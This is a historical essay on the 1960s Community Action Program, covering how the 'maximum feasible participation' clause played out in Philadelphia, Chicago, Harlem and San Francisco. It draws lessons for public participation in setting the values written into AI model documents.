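# What the 1960s Community Action Programs Teach About Letting Communities Set AI Model Values

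## What the community action program was and what power it gave away

The Community Action Program, part of President Lyndon Johnson's war on poverty, paid local bodies to plan and run their own antipoverty work with United States government money. Congress created it in the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, which Johnson signed on August 20. The local bodies, called community action agencies, each had their own board. Some were arms of a city or county government, but most were private nonprofit corporations. A single agency might offer reading classes, job counseling, health care and legal aid. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, in *Intergovernmental Relations in the Poverty Program* (1966), counted 513 agencies in September 1965. The Center for the Study of Federalism, in *Economic Opportunity Act of 1964*, puts the number at 1,600 by 1968.

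Unusually for federal grants to localities, community action grants required that the people a program served take part in designing and running it, up to "maximum feasible participation." Congress never defined that phrase, so local boards received federal money without a clear rule for how much participation was required. The fights that followed make the program a useful case for anyone who wants the public to share in decisions that an institution now makes alone, such as which values an AI model should follow.

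### The Act and its undefined clause

White House budget officials first pictured community action as a demonstration in ten communities, five urban and five rural. In February 1964 Johnson put Sargent Shriver, the director of the Peace Corps, in charge of antipoverty planning. Shriver disliked the idea of scattered demonstrations and wanted something that would rouse the public, so community action went into the antipoverty bill as a national program. The Senate passed the bill 61 to 34 and the House 226 to 185.

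In section 202 Congress defined a community action program by four features:

1. It mobilizes the public or private resources of some area, which could be anything from a town to a whole state, against poverty.
2. It provides services and other activities on a large enough scale to promise progress toward eliminating poverty or one of its causes.
3. Its organizers develop, conduct and administer it with the "maximum feasible participation" of people living in the area and "members of the groups served."
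4. A public agency or a private nonprofit one runs or coordinates it, so long as the agency is not a political party.

The third feature is the participation clause, which covers the whole life of a program, from the first plan to daily management. But Congress set no number of seats for the poor and no method of choosing who would fill them. It also named two populations that don't fully overlap, since a landlord living in a poor neighborhood is a resident of the area but not a member of the group served. Congress didn't specify who would judge what was "feasible" either. In practice, that was the Director of the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the new agency that Congress placed in the Executive Office of the President to approve and fund the local programs. Section 202 let the Director add any further criteria he thought appropriate.

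Attorney General Robert Kennedy gave a House subcommittee a strong reading of the clause. He testified that the institutions that affect the poor "plan programs for the poor, not with them," and that the bill would give the poor a real voice in those institutions. OEO's written guidance was weaker. It called participation a continuing objective and asked for at least one representative from each neighborhood where a program would concentrate its work. Agencies were to choose these representatives through forums, nominations and ballots "whenever feasible." OEO also counted it as participation when agencies hired residents, surveyed them, set up neighborhood councils to give advice, or let people protest a plan.

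This guidance had a large loophole. If an agency found it infeasible to seat residents on its governing board, OEO would accept a policy advisory committee instead, so an agency could satisfy the rule without giving the poor a vote.

Early figures suggest that most agencies did better than that, though not by a wide margin. In a sample of 50 boards from September 1965, people from the groups served held 27 percent of the seats. OEO warned that this figure was of doubtful reliability because applicants had filled in the form inconsistently, but the Advisory Commission got almost the same number, 26.9 percent, from its own survey of 192 agency directors. In the OEO sample, 80 percent of these members were appointed, but in the survey, 95 agencies reported appointing their representatives of the poor and 94 reported holding elections.

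### Around the governor and the mayor

The federal government usually sent such grants through state or local governments, but the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) could send community action money directly to a private corporation less than a year old.

To qualify, a private organization needed a record of concern with poverty, or the backing of a public agency or of another organization with such a record. It then had to show its proposal to the area's chief elected official, the school superintendent, the welfare director and several others, and report their comments in its application. OEO called this a checkpoint procedure. The officials could object, but neither the Act nor OEO's rules required their approval.

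Next the agency sent the application to OEO. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights organization, told local groups in Louisiana in its *Community Action Guide* (1965) that they did not have to pass anything through the governor or a state agency. The plan went to the governor only after OEO had approved it, and the governor then had thirty days to disapprove it.

The administration accepted that veto late, during the House debate, to win over southern Democrats, some of whom saw parts of the bill as an invasion of states' rights. It mattered less than either side expected. The Office of Economic Opportunity, in its administrative history of the Johnson years, counted 28 vetoes in 21,000 grants by September 1967, or one in 750. Congress had weakened the veto in 1965 by letting the Director override it. The count leaves out any project that an agency dropped or reshaped because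 it expected a veto, so the governors may have had more influence than the count suggests.

Members of Shriver's planning group gave the Advisory Commission's staff several reasons for bypassing elected mayors. They feared that the established network of officials and welfare agencies, which in many places included local government, would take over the program. They worried most about the South, where they doubted that officials would treat the Black poor fairly. A more practical reason may have mattered as much. In many cities, no single government controlled the services that poor people used. Independent boards ran the schools, counties usually ran public assistance, and the employment office answered to the state. A nonprofit corporation could bring all of these bodies together without changing any government's boundaries.

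Several big-city mayors told Congress in 1964 that local government should control the program, but the subcommittee members showed little reaction. Even so, a 1965 Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) study of 52 agencies, which OEO considered representative, found that local officials had appointed 60 percent of all board members. A private charter made an agency legally separate from city hall, but in many places the mayor still picked most of the board.

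The arrangement had some precedent. The Department of Agriculture had long run crop programs through county committees of three farmers, elected by their neighbors, who set acreage allotments and penalties. Morton Grodzins, a scholar of federalism, complained that these committees drained talent and attention from county government, and called the system a game of "charades with local democracy." The Advisory Commission thought this criticism overlooked the fact that Washington paid nearly the whole cost and counties were unwilling to share it. The same could be said of community action, where Washington paid up to 90 percent of costs for the first two years.

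Congress let agencies contribute the remaining 10 percent in kind. A cash-only rule might have given city hall leverage over them. CORE told its readers that they could count the rental value of a borrowed church building and the work of a full-time volunteer, valued at $3,000 a year. A neighborhood group with no money and no friends in local government could therefore meet the requirement.

### What a board could decide

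Inside an approved grant, a board had wide discretion. CORE's guide lists the choices in some detail, and the Act and OEO's rules supply the limits:

| Matter | The board's part | Washington's part |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Choosing the activities, the methods and the families to help | Approving the program before paying for it |
| Budget | Drawing up the budget and authorizing spending | Setting the size of the grant and the federal share |
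| Staff | Hiring, including residents without formal education | Setting basic standards and requiring a loyalty affidavit |
| Contractors | Running a project directly or contracting it out | Barring some uses, such as general aid to schools |
| Board seats | Deciding how to fill them | Setting minimum representation, with waivers |
| Further grants | Applying | Saying yes or no |

In practice the full board often passed these powers to an executive committee. Of 199 agencies that answered the Advisory Commission's survey, 122 had one. Among the committees whose powers the agencies described, more than half appointed key staff and settled major policy questions, nearly half approved the budget, and about a third gave final authorization for expenditures. The poor or their representatives made up about 8 percent of executive committee members, against 27 percent of full boards, while local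 governments held about 35 percent. The poor therefore decided less than their share of board seats suggests. An OEO official told the commission's staff that the office wanted more poor people on executive committees and expected service on full boards to prepare them for it.

According to OEO's history, its reviewers turned down programs that needed staff nobody could find, programs with exorbitant costs per person, and programs "opposed by the people they were proposed to help." That last test gave residents an indirect veto, but only if officials in Washington heard about their opposition. Headquarters kept the power to approve applications until December 1966, when Shriver let regional directors approve about 90 percent of them. This moved the decision closer to the agencies, but OEO still made it.

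The Act allowed the Director to make grants but did not require him to. An agency that had hired staff, rented offices and raised hopes in a neighborhood was not entitled to another year's money. The federal share was also due to fall to 50 percent after August 1966 unless the Director made an exception under rules he wrote.

OEO was the agencies' sponsor, meaning the body that grants authority or money to a participatory body and can take it back. It gave the agencies' boards considerable power. A board could decide which neighborhood got a health clinic, who ran it and who got the jobs there, and few poor Americans had held that sort of power over a public budget before. But the boards did not have binding authority, meaning a formal right to make decisions that the sponsor cannot override case by case, and the authority they did have lasted only as long as the grant.

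### Three designs in one statute

The people who planned community action had roughly three ideas of what an agency was for, and many seem to have held more than one at a time.

On the simplest view of the program, a community action agency coordinated services. Schools, clinics, welfare offices and employment offices each dealt with one part of a poor family's trouble, and families went without help when their problems involved several offices. OEO's first annual report gave the example of a family living in bad housing because the father had no job. He had no job because he had no skills, and poor health kept him out of training. An agency that linked the services could treat these problems together. The idea owed much to the Ford Foundation's "gray areas" grants, named for run-down city districts. The foundation paid for coordinated programs in several cities and in North Carolina, mostly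 through corporations set up for the purpose. Residents matter in this design chiefly because they know which services fail them.

The gray areas grants were also a model for collaboration with local government, in which the agency was a partnership among people who already held local power, with the poor added. In New Haven, a showpiece of the program, the new corporation had a nine-member board representing the mayor, the redevelopment agency, the board of education, private social agencies, a citizens' group and Yale University. Shriver's planners liked the nonprofit form partly because it let a strong mayor found the agency and keep control of it through appointments.

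The third picture, of poor people organizing to change the institutions around them, grew out of work on juvenile delinquency. In 1958 the Henry Street settlement, a neighborhood charity in New York, asked the Columbia University School of Social Work for help with a delinquency program. Two professors, Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin, devised the research project behind what became Mobilization for Youth. They argued that slum teenagers wanted ordinary things, could not get them legitimately, and turned to illegitimate means out of frustration. If so, treating individual delinquents could not prevent more delinquency, and the remedy had to be what they called the "reorganization of slum communities."

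Their theory reached Washington quickly. Ohlin became the chief intellectual guide of President Kennedy's committee on juvenile delinquency, which paid for planning in sixteen cities and gave Mobilization for Youth money to carry out its plans. Sanford Kravitz, who coordinated the committee's programs and later worked at OEO, concluded that existing antipoverty efforts had almost entirely excluded residents from planning. But the delinquency projects weren't purely efforts to mobilize the poor either. By Kravitz's account, the committee's staff believed that the schools and welfare agencies would be reformed through expert understanding, political clout and new money, none of which has to come from the poor.

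The designs can coexist for a long time if nobody forces a choice between them. A conflict could arise if the residents on a board wanted to spend grant money organizing tenants against the city housing authority. A coordinator would see this as damaging the agency's relationship with a service it needs. A mayor who regards the agency as a joint venture would wonder why it is attacking the city. Someone who wants to mobilize the poor would see this as the purpose of the grant.

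The Act doesn't settle such a case. The first feature in its definition favors coordination, and the third can support mobilization. The fourth allows public or private agencies, so the agency could belong to the mayor or oppose the mayor. The administration had described the local organization as "broadly representative" of its community, which would at least have suggested a coalition, but Congress left that phrase out of the definition. In its guidance, OEO then told each broadly based agency to link the service systems, include a representative of the chief elected official, and involve residents as fully as it could. Ryan LaRochelle, a political scientist, later sorted 98 agencies by the design each had followed. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Labor Department official in 1964, centered his critique on the planners' confusion.

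### Arnstein's ladder

Since the law permitted so many arrangements, "participation" could describe almost anything. Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, offered a way to tell the arrangements apart. She ranked them by how much power citizens had over the final result. From the bottom, the eight rungs are:

1. Manipulation: officials involve citizens in order to win support for a plan they have already made.
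2. Therapy: officials treat the participants as people in need of a cure, and try to change them instead of the program.
3. Informing: officials tell citizens about plans and rights, usually with no channel for a reply.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions, through surveys, neighborhood meetings and public hearings, without any assurance that the answers will count.
5. Placation: a few hand-picked citizens get seats and may advise or plan, while officials keep the right to decide.
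6. Partnership: citizens and officials negotiate, and share the decisions.
7. Delegated power: citizens hold the dominant say over a particular plan or program, for example through a majority of seats.
8. Citizen control: citizens govern the program and manage it.

Arnstein classed the bottom two rungs as nonparticipation, the next three as degrees of tokenism, and the top three as degrees of citizen power. She considered informing and consulting people legitimate steps toward fuller participation, but objected when citizens got nothing more. She called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless," because officials could claim to have heard every side and then benefit only some. She thought this had happened in most of the thousand or so community action programs of the time.

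The seat counts from 1965 fit her judgment fairly well. A board on which the poor hold a quarter of the seats, often by appointment, looks like placation unless the other members have some reason to bargain with them. But the same sentence of the Act also allowed agencies with only an advisory committee, which were on the consultation rung, and agencies where residents held a majority, which could reach delegated power.

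The ladder measures how much power moves from officials to citizens. It is less useful for judging which citizens receive it. A board that a neighborhood chose in a well-attended election and one that a small faction packed could both be on the eighth rung.

### What a value document is

A value document is the set of written principles that an AI developer trains or instructs its model to follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. These documents cover matters such as when a model should refuse a request, how it should handle contested political questions, and whose instructions take priority when the developer, a business using the model and a member of the public want different things.

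The document can shape the model during training. In one common method, the model produces several answers to the same question, and human graders or another model pick the one that better fits the principles. The developer then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers can also train a model on the text itself, or on examples of reasoning that applies it. Without any training, they can influence the model's replies by placing written instructions ahead of a user's conversation. Training produces strong tendencies, but a model can still depart from its document. How closely it follows a given principle depends on the wording, the examples, the graders, and how much weight the developer gives that principle against others.

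## Philadelphia and Chicago: representatives of the poor under strong mayors

Congress let each city decide how to choose representatives of the poor. Philadelphia held elections in its poor neighborhoods, while in Chicago, Mayor Richard Daley and officials under him chose the representatives. Both mayors kept control of the program, but this is more surprising in Philadelphia, because the city had done much of what advocates of participation wanted.

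### Philadelphia's elected councils

Mayor James Tate's first plan for an antipoverty agency was rejected. Its replacement, in early 1965, set up the Philadelphia Antipoverty Action Committee and gave the poor elected representatives in it. The city marked out a dozen poor areas, each with its own neighborhood council. Residents aged 21 and over could vote at one of four polling places in their area, each for up to twelve candidates. The winners served without pay.

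Residents elected their neighborhood councils directly, and the councils then sent delegates to the citywide committee, which decided how to spend the money. Residents therefore had only an indirect say in that committee, where their delegates sat alongside people Tate had appointed.

Candidates also had to have incomes below a set limit, to keep better-off residents from taking seats meant for the poor. Paul Peterson's study of community action in three cities, *Forms of Representation* (1970), found that officials did not enforce the limit very rigidly. Even so, the great majority of council members had incomes under it, and the rest were only slightly better off.

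The winners were much like the residents of their neighborhoods. In three areas Peterson picked at random, 72 percent of the representatives were Black, 25 percent were white and 3 percent were Spanish-speaking. Arthur Shostak, a sociologist who followed the program closely, estimated that about 80 percent of the representatives citywide were nonwhite. Women made up 61 percent of the candidates and won 73 percent of the seats, so a woman who ran was about 1.7 times as likely to win as a man.

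Shostak (1966), in *Promoting Participation of the Poor*, called Philadelphia the only city that had so far helped the poor elect their own representatives to its antipoverty committee. Many of the elections other agencies reported to the Advisory Commission were probably votes at neighborhood meetings rather than public ballots on Philadelphia's scale.

### Turnout

Few people voted. Time's late-1965 news report *Cities* reported 13,495 voters in that year's election. Turnout was 2.6 percent, which implies about half a million eligible adults. It rose to 5.4 percent in 1966 and fell to 3.5 percent in 1967.

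Other cities did no better. Time's *Poverty* (May 1966) gives figures for Los Angeles and Cleveland, and a slightly different one for Philadelphia, 2.7 percent. *The Washington Dilemma* (Frost, 1966) reported similar failures in Kansas City and in Chester, Pennsylvania. *The Community Action Program and the Development of Black Political Leadership* (Eisinger, 1978) cites a national estimate by the economist Sar Levitan.

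| Poverty election | Turnout |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1965 | 2.6 percent |
| Philadelphia, 1966 | 5.4 percent |
| Philadelphia, 1967 | 3.5 percent |
| Los Angeles | under 1 percent |
| Cleveland | 4 percent |
| Typical agency board election | under 5 percent |

OEO had spent $61,000 on the Los Angeles election. In March 1966 its director, Sargent Shriver, told a congressional committee that OEO might stop paying for such votes. By May, according to Time, he had given up on elections, but Philadelphia continued to hold them.

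Philadelphians did vote for mayor. *1967 Philadelphia mayoral election*, an encyclopedia article, gives a turnout of 73 percent for the race in which Tate narrowly kept his office, the same year that turnout in the poverty election was 3.5 percent. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the mayoral figure is probably a share of registered voters, and it covers the whole city, including wards where people vote more. But those differences can't account for a gap this large. People who would turn out to choose a mayor stayed home when asked to choose a neighborhood council, and anyone planning a public vote on an AI model's values would have to expect something similar.

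The low turnout also affected who won. The 1965 election had four polling places in each of twelve areas, and each polling place drew an average of about 280 voters. With so few voters, a large family or a busy church could do much to elect a candidate. Political scientists call this friends-and-neighbors voting, and Peterson tested for it by checking whether turnout was higher in the parts of an area where more candidates lived.

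He had to estimate turnout for each part, because the city had recorded the number of voters only for whole areas. What he did have was the number of votes each candidate received at each polling place. He assumed that voters everywhere used the same share of their twelve votes, which gives

voters in a section = voters in the area × (votes cast in the section ÷ votes cast in the area).

A section that cast 30 percent of an area's votes would be credited with 30 percent of the area's voters. On these estimates, turnout correlated strongly with the number of local candidates. The method may explain part of the correlation, because if people with several neighbors on the ballot used more of their twelve votes, the formula would overcount them. Peterson acknowledged this but argued that such behavior would also be friends-and-neighbors voting. That seems right, though it means the study is better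 evidence of why people voted for particular candidates than of what brought them to the polls.

### How Tate kept control

Tate could control the program without winning the council elections. He worked mainly through Samuel Evans, whom he appointed to the citywide committee in 1965, and Charles Bowser, who ran its staff. According to Temple University Libraries' *Samuel L. Evans Papers*, Evans had chaired the committee that brought 18,000 Philadelphians to the 1963 March on Washington. Tate could therefore put the program under a Black leader who had his own civil rights record but held his seat because the mayor had appointed him.

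The elected members started at a disadvantage to the staff. They served unpaid in their spare time, while Bowser's employees dealt with the program every day. Federal grants came with budgets, deadlines and pages of rules, which a council member would have had to learn before challenging a staff recommendation.

The leadership had a stronger hold through funding. A neighborhood council could propose a project, but it went ahead only if the people running the citywide program chose to fund it, and Tate's allies had a large say in that choice. A council that wanted a day care center or a job training class therefore had good reason to stay on friendly terms with them, whatever its voters thought of the mayor.

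Philadelphia's representatives also had some influence over which residents were hired as "nonprofessionals," aides who needed no formal credentials. The income limit made this influence especially valuable. Everyone on a council was poor or nearly so, as were most of their friends and relatives, and a steady job for one of them could matter more than a vote on the citywide budget. The leadership could satisfy a representative with a few jobs and keep the larger decisions for itself.

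This was capture, which happens when an organized group, party or official controls a participatory body but has different interests from the people the body is supposed to represent. It did not require anyone to rig an election or shut down a council.

In November 1965 Shostak published what Peterson calls a glowing picture of poor people taking part in policymaking. By 1966 he told the American Sociological Association that the poor had been "rendered as powerless as ever." Peterson thought this was an exaggeration, since the representatives still influenced jobs, but he took Shostak's reversal as a sign of how far their position had declined.

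In 1966 some Philadelphians who opposed the leadership put up a reform slate, and there was also a boycott. Turnout that year was the highest of the three, perhaps because there was more to vote about, but about 19 in 20 eligible people still did not vote. The challenge did not dislodge Tate's allies. By the summer of 1969, according to Temple University Libraries, Evans was chairman of the whole operation.

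### Chicago's appointed committee

Daley avoided most of this trouble by not holding contested elections. He set up a 75-member Committee on Urban Opportunity and made himself chairman. Time described the membership as weighted toward city hall and reported that Daley had kept tight control of the $21 million the city had received by late 1965.

Chicago delivered services through seven neighborhood centers, and each neighborhood had representatives on the citywide body. According to Peterson, officials controlled these seats too, with the director choosing the representatives. Near the end of his research, in the spring of 1966, the neighborhood councils seemed likely to start choosing at least one representative each. A Philadelphia resident who disliked the program could run for a seat, while a Chicago resident first had to persuade an official to offer one.

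The Woodlawn Organization, a militant neighborhood group, got no place on the committee. The group's members picketed outside the committee's first-anniversary banquet, where Daley presided. Daley answered the charge that ward politicians dominated the program by asking, "What's wrong with the politician," so long as he was doing his job properly.

A mayor elected by the whole city, as Daley was, can reasonably claim a better mandate than a council chosen by 3 percent of a neighborhood. But his mandate came from everyone in Chicago, most of whom were not poor, and the participation clause concerned the people the program served. A mayor could be popular across the city and still run a welfare office or a housing program in a way that its users hated.

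OEO did put some pressure on Daley. Time reported in 1966 that Shriver had held up money for Chicago and Los Angeles because the poor were badly represented on their boards. Delaying money was a much weaker sanction than refusing it, however. A senior antipoverty official told Frost that there were local political problems "that you have to live with." Frost thought the Johnson administration was unwilling to anger mayors who delivered the Democratic vote. He reported that OEO had stopped insisting that poor people fill a third of each board and had begun to stress members from poor areas, whether or not those members were poor. He also expected the failed elections in other cities to strengthen the mayors further, since it was harder for OEO to demand a method that had drawn so few voters.

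The Chicago Department of Family and Support Services' *2019 Membership Listing* (2019) shows that Daley's committee still existed, by then as an advisory board to a city department. Its members included a state representative, the Illinois secretary of state (who attended by proxy) and at least one member listed as representing clients.

### Peterson's comparison of three cities

The difference between the two cities raises the question of how much the method of choosing representatives matters if the mayor is strong either way. Peterson's study is the most careful attempt at an answer from the time. Between June 1965 and August 1966, he interviewed more than 175 people in Chicago, Philadelphia, New York and Washington, including representatives of the poor, officials, heads of welfare agencies, civil rights leaders and reporters. He also went to meetings and read minutes and newspaper coverage.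 In each city, he or his colleagues looked closely at three neighborhoods.

He borrowed his categories from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who had argued that people use the word "representation" for several different things:

- **Formal representation** is the way representatives get their seats, such as by election or appointment.
- **Descriptive representation** is how closely they resemble their constituents. Peterson counted only social characteristics such as income and race.
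- **Interest representation** is whose interests they pursue. A representative might want a job for a cousin, or better schools for the whole neighborhood.
- **Actual representation** is how much influence they have over what the program does.

A city could do well on one kind of representation and poorly on another. Philadelphia did well on descriptive representation because its council members were poor and largely nonwhite, and its formal procedure was more democratic than Chicago's. Yet its representatives were losing influence during Peterson's study. He rated actual representation in Chicago "very low" and remarked that one could also call it purely symbolic, since even a powerless representative can make constituents feel good about a program.

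Peterson argued that the four kinds of representation affected one another, and that these effects began with the mayor's power. Competing groups in a city fought over how to select representatives, and the method depended on their political resources. In Chicago, Daley was strong enough to have representatives appointed. New York's mayor was weaker and faced a vigorous reform movement, and in four areas the city recognized organizations that community leaders had formed themselves.

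How representatives were chosen, along with their social backgrounds, then influenced what they wanted. Philadelphia's small ballots favored people who were well known on their own block. The income limit kept out middle-class neighborhood leaders, who were often the most inclined to press for the interests of a whole group. Peterson noticed the same effect in Oakland, California, where representatives had to earn less than $3,000 a year. A rule meant to keep better-off people from dominating the poor could therefore leave the poor with representatives who were easier for the mayor to satisfy.

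Representatives' goals in turn affected how much influence they had. Those who wanted a few jobs could get them without changing the program, while representatives of the poor in East Harlem tried to change the structure and policies of the local schools. But influence also gave people in a neighborhood more to fight over, and the fighting changed whose interests the representatives pursued. These fights became bitter in Harlem and San Francisco, where rival groups each claimed to speak for a neighborhood.

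The argument is persuasive about these three cities but weaker as a general theory, because they differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. Philadelphia had elections, an income limit, very low turnout and a mayor with firm control of the money, all at once. We can't tell from Peterson's data whether elected representatives would have done better if any one of these had been different. His study also ended in August 1966, before many programs had settled down, and his New York neighborhoods were simply the first three where a program was running.

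In *Race and Authority in Urban Politics*, Greenstone and Peterson later added Los Angeles and Detroit to the comparison. They concluded that electing low-income representatives was an ineffective way to represent the interests of the poor, although democratic reformers preferred it. They also thought that conservative, liberal and radical critics had all underrated how much racial division shaped the program. Five cities is a small sample, but their conclusion about elections fits what happened in Philadelphia, at least where the mayor's allies controlled staff and funding. It is less clear that elections would fail if the elected members had their own budget and staff.

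### What participants took away

One argument for the program holds even if the boards had little power. Someone who sat on a board for a few years might learn to run for office, read a budget and bargain with officials, and use those skills elsewhere. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, otherwise one of the program's harshest critics, guessed that its most important long-run effect might be a new generation of Black urban leaders.

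Eisinger tested this guess in 1977 by telephoning a national sample of Black mayors, city council members and state representatives. Of the 285 sampled, 210 gave usable interviews. Among the 180 first elected after 1964, 42 (23 percent) had worked or served in a community action agency before winning office, and the share rose over time. Twenty-six of the 42 had been elected board members, the position that looked weak in Philadelphia. Most had served in the same town where they later ran.

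These officials described the usual benefits of serving on a board. One had become "known in the community" through the work, and others had learned how local government operated or how to get federal grants. Fifty-two percent of them sat in a state legislature, compared with 32 percent of other Black officials who had a civil rights background but no community action experience. Eisinger's explanation is that people became known through an agency in one poor neighborhood, which was too small a base for a citywide race but about right for a legislative district.

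Fifteen people in the community action group had drawn their main campaign workers from an existing organization, and for 13 of them it was a grassroots group rather than a party. The numbers are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that the program simply fed every capable representative into party organizations like the one Mayor Daley ran.

It is less clear that community action caused these careers. Thirty-eight of the 42 had also been active in civil rights organizations, which could have taught them much the same things. Eisinger could not tell whether the agencies made people ambitious or attracted people who already were, and suspected that both happened. Eisinger also guessed that tens of thousands of poor or minority people had served on boards or held responsible jobs in the agencies. Because the survey covered only people who won office, it can't show how many of these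 people gained nothing from the experience.

Still, the finding is hard to dismiss, and Greenstone and Peterson accepted something like it. In a 1977 retrospective that Eisinger cites, they wrote that the program had "contributed to black incorporation in the body politic." This is compatible with their low opinion of poverty elections, because a board seat could help someone start a political career even if it gave them little power to help the neighborhood at the time. Any later benefit to the neighborhood would depend on what those politicians did in office, which Eisinger's survey did not measure.

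## Harlem and San Francisco: rival groups claiming to speak for a neighborhood

No group in Philadelphia or Chicago was as powerful as the mayor, but in Harlem and San Francisco several groups could plausibly claim to speak for the same poor neighborhood. The Act's participation clause gave no rule for choosing among them.

### Harlem: two organizations and one plan

Kenneth Clark was a psychologist who had helped the NAACP, a civil rights organization, win the 1954 Supreme Court case against school segregation. In 1962 he founded Harlem Youth Opportunities Unlimited (HARYOU) with several ministers, community leaders and officials. According to NYC Municipal Archives' *Harlem Youth Opportunities Unlimited*, Mayor Robert Wagner and a neighborhood association gave HARYOU $230,000 for an eighteen-month study and a plan to reduce poverty and delinquency. Richard Cloward, whose theory of delinquency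 lay behind Mobilization for Youth, lent Clark his principal assistant to help design the program. CUNY Graduate Center's *Dr. Clark, Harlem and the War on Poverty* puts the plan's cost at $110 million over three years.

Adam Clayton Powell, Harlem's congressman, chaired the House Committee on Education and Labor, which handled the antipoverty legislation. He set up a rival organization, Associated Community Teams (ACT). According to the encyclopedia article *War on Poverty*, he then insisted that HARYOU merge with it. Clark resigned after the merger, and Livingston Wingate, ACT's executive director and Powell's assistant, took over the combined agency, HARYOU-ACT.

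Clark gave his side in 1976, in the interviews that make up Columbia University's *Kenneth Clark* (2006). He said he had expected Powell to leave HARYOU alone, because ACT had its own staff and appropriation and took nothing from HARYOU during the planning. Then Powell read the finished plan and telephoned. By Clark's account, Powell called the plan brilliant, said that with Clark's brains and his own power they would "split millions," and said he couldn't let such a thing come into "my community without my being in control." Clark offered him a free hand with ACT if HARYOU could stay independent, but Powell answered that an independent HARYOU would be a danger to him. Clark said he then suggested that the program could be "a monument to you," and Powell told him not to be such a baby.

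These are Clark's memories of private conversations, recalled more than a decade after he lost the fight. He is the only source for the remark about splitting millions, so it remains an unproven accusation. The struggle over control is better documented. While the executive director's job was still open, Time's *Nation* reported that Powell was threatening to hamstring the venture unless he got a veto over the choice. The job went to Powell's own assistant.

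Powell had a good claim to speak for Harlem, though, because its voters had repeatedly elected him. Nobody had elected Clark, whose standing came from his profession, his powerful friends and a grant from the mayor. Residents who thought HARYOU's plan was wrong for Harlem couldn't vote Clark out. But Powell didn't let residents decide the dispute either, and settled it using his power as a committee chairman in Washington.

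Clark's only remedy was to leave. In 1967 he founded a research center with $190,000 from a private foundation, and he later wrote a book about community action. Residents who had preferred an independent HARYOU had no similar option. They could have complained to OEO, but OEO's legislation went through Powell's committee.

### The Harlem accounts

By May 1966, Time reported, HARYOU-ACT had received barely $10 million, including $3,456,096 from OEO. Close to $400,000 "could not be traced." OEO cut off its money for five weeks while the agency began an audit, which Wingate supervised.

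The suspension was official, but the $400,000 figure, about 4 percent of what the agency had received, came from Time and not from an auditor. Somebody may have pocketed the undocumented money, or it may have gone to wages and rent in a new organization that kept poor records. Time clearly leaned toward the worse explanation, since it called Wingate a "henchman" of Powell and the whole program a "tragic fiasco." Its May article also described Wingate as still directing the agency, although it had reported in late 1965 that he had stepped down. An audit carried out under Wingate, who was responsible for the accounts, could not have cleared him very convincingly, whatever it found.

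### San Francisco's fight for a majority

San Francisco's dispute began between the mayor and nearly everyone else. In September 1964 Mayor John Shelley appointed an Economic Opportunity Council to run the program, with an Executive Committee to make most decisions. He filled both mainly with white politicians, businessmen and union officials. The fullest recent account is *Precarious City* (Martin, 2014), a history of the city's poorer workers. It draws heavily on *Power and Participation in the San Francisco Community Action Program, 1964-1967* (Becker and Myhill, 1967), by two Berkeley graduate students who used an OEO grant to observe the program in one neighborhood for two years.

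City officials decided which places counted as poor communities. They chose four "target areas": Bayview-Hunters Point, Chinatown-North Beach, the Mission and the Western Addition. Together these held 61 percent of the city's families with incomes under $4,000. The other 39 percent lived elsewhere and had no neighborhood board to speak for them, though the city later added a fifth area downtown.

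The established Black leadership, mostly ministers and professionals, acted first, forming a Minority Action Committee in October 1964 and asking Shelley to make it the official channel for antipoverty money in all four areas, including Chinatown. These leaders had been at odds with a younger group, many of them in CORE, who had spent the spring organizing sit-ins at a grand hotel and a row of car dealerships. One prominent lawyer had said that such tactics discredited the whole movement. Shelley turned the committee down in December, which brought the two factions together.

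On February 26, 1965, residents and activists packed a Baptist church in the Western Addition to form Citizens United Against Poverty, a coalition of more than 25 groups. Wilfred Ussery, who led the local CORE chapter, told them, "We can no longer have selected Negroes sit downtown for us." The coalition demanded that poor people hold a majority on the Executive Committee. It also wanted staff jobs for residents without formal education, and resident committees in each area to approve programs, budgets and hiring.

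Shelley did not reply for months. On July 9 he accepted a majority for the poor on the Executive Committee, but then moved the committee's decisions to the full Council, which he still controlled. Residents walked out of a Council meeting on August 15 and began a boycott. On August 31 more than fifty speakers supported them before an overflowing crowd at City Hall. The next day Shelley agreed to enlarge the Council so that elected representatives of the target areas would have the majority there too.

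The coalition won because it could hurt Shelley. Carleton Goodlett, who owned a Black newspaper and spoke for the coalition, had publicly reminded Shelley that he owed his election to the "Black belts." The boycott may also have worried him, because a program that poor residents refused to attend would have struggled to meet the Act's participation requirement. Shelley's move in July is also a warning to anyone negotiating for seats, because he made a committee unimportant after residents had won a majority on it.

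### What the Western Addition did with its power

The Western Addition, a mostly Black neighborhood near downtown, had picked its own organizing committee in March 1965, months before the citywide victory. About a hundred representatives of community groups, social agencies and churches met at a community center and elected a slate of Ussery's allies. All but one of those elected were African American, in an area where about one resident in ten was Japanese American, and only two came from the older civil rights leadership. Because only representatives of organizations voted, residents who belonged to none seem to have had no say.

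Almost all of the winners had worked with Freedom House, a local project opposing the city's redevelopment plan. The city wanted to redevelop 72 blocks of the neighborhood, with only 200 low-income homes for the people displaced. The winners had come to believe that an unorganized neighborhood would get whatever the city chose to give it, so they put most of their money into organizing instead of services. Their plan divided the area into units of ten square blocks, each with an elected council of thirty people. The councils would discuss jobs, schools and housing, and send representatives to the area board.

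All this delayed services. In January 1966 Arthur Coleman, the chairman of the citywide Council, gave a reporter a list of seven programs, together worth more than $450,000, that target areas had refused. Six were for the Western Addition. The list included tutoring for high school students, health screening and a health center. The board objected mainly because outside agencies would run the programs.

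That position was tested on January 15, when the board held a public meeting about a program to be run by the Family Services Agency, a private charity. A minister on Ussery's side argued that residents should organize first and choose services afterward. Ussery asked whether they would "again settle for the few crumbs given by a white social service agency." According to Becker and Myhill, the audience objected to giving up the money and questioned the board's motives. After a heated debate, the board approved the program.

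In March Ussery and his ally Ken Simmons had to tell an angry meeting that federal officials had rejected some of the proposals residents had written themselves. Simmons said the program made Congress nervous. Ussery said the Western Addition was the only area whose proposals came from a neighborhood council. They may have been right, but they also had an obvious reason to blame politics rather than the quality of the applications.

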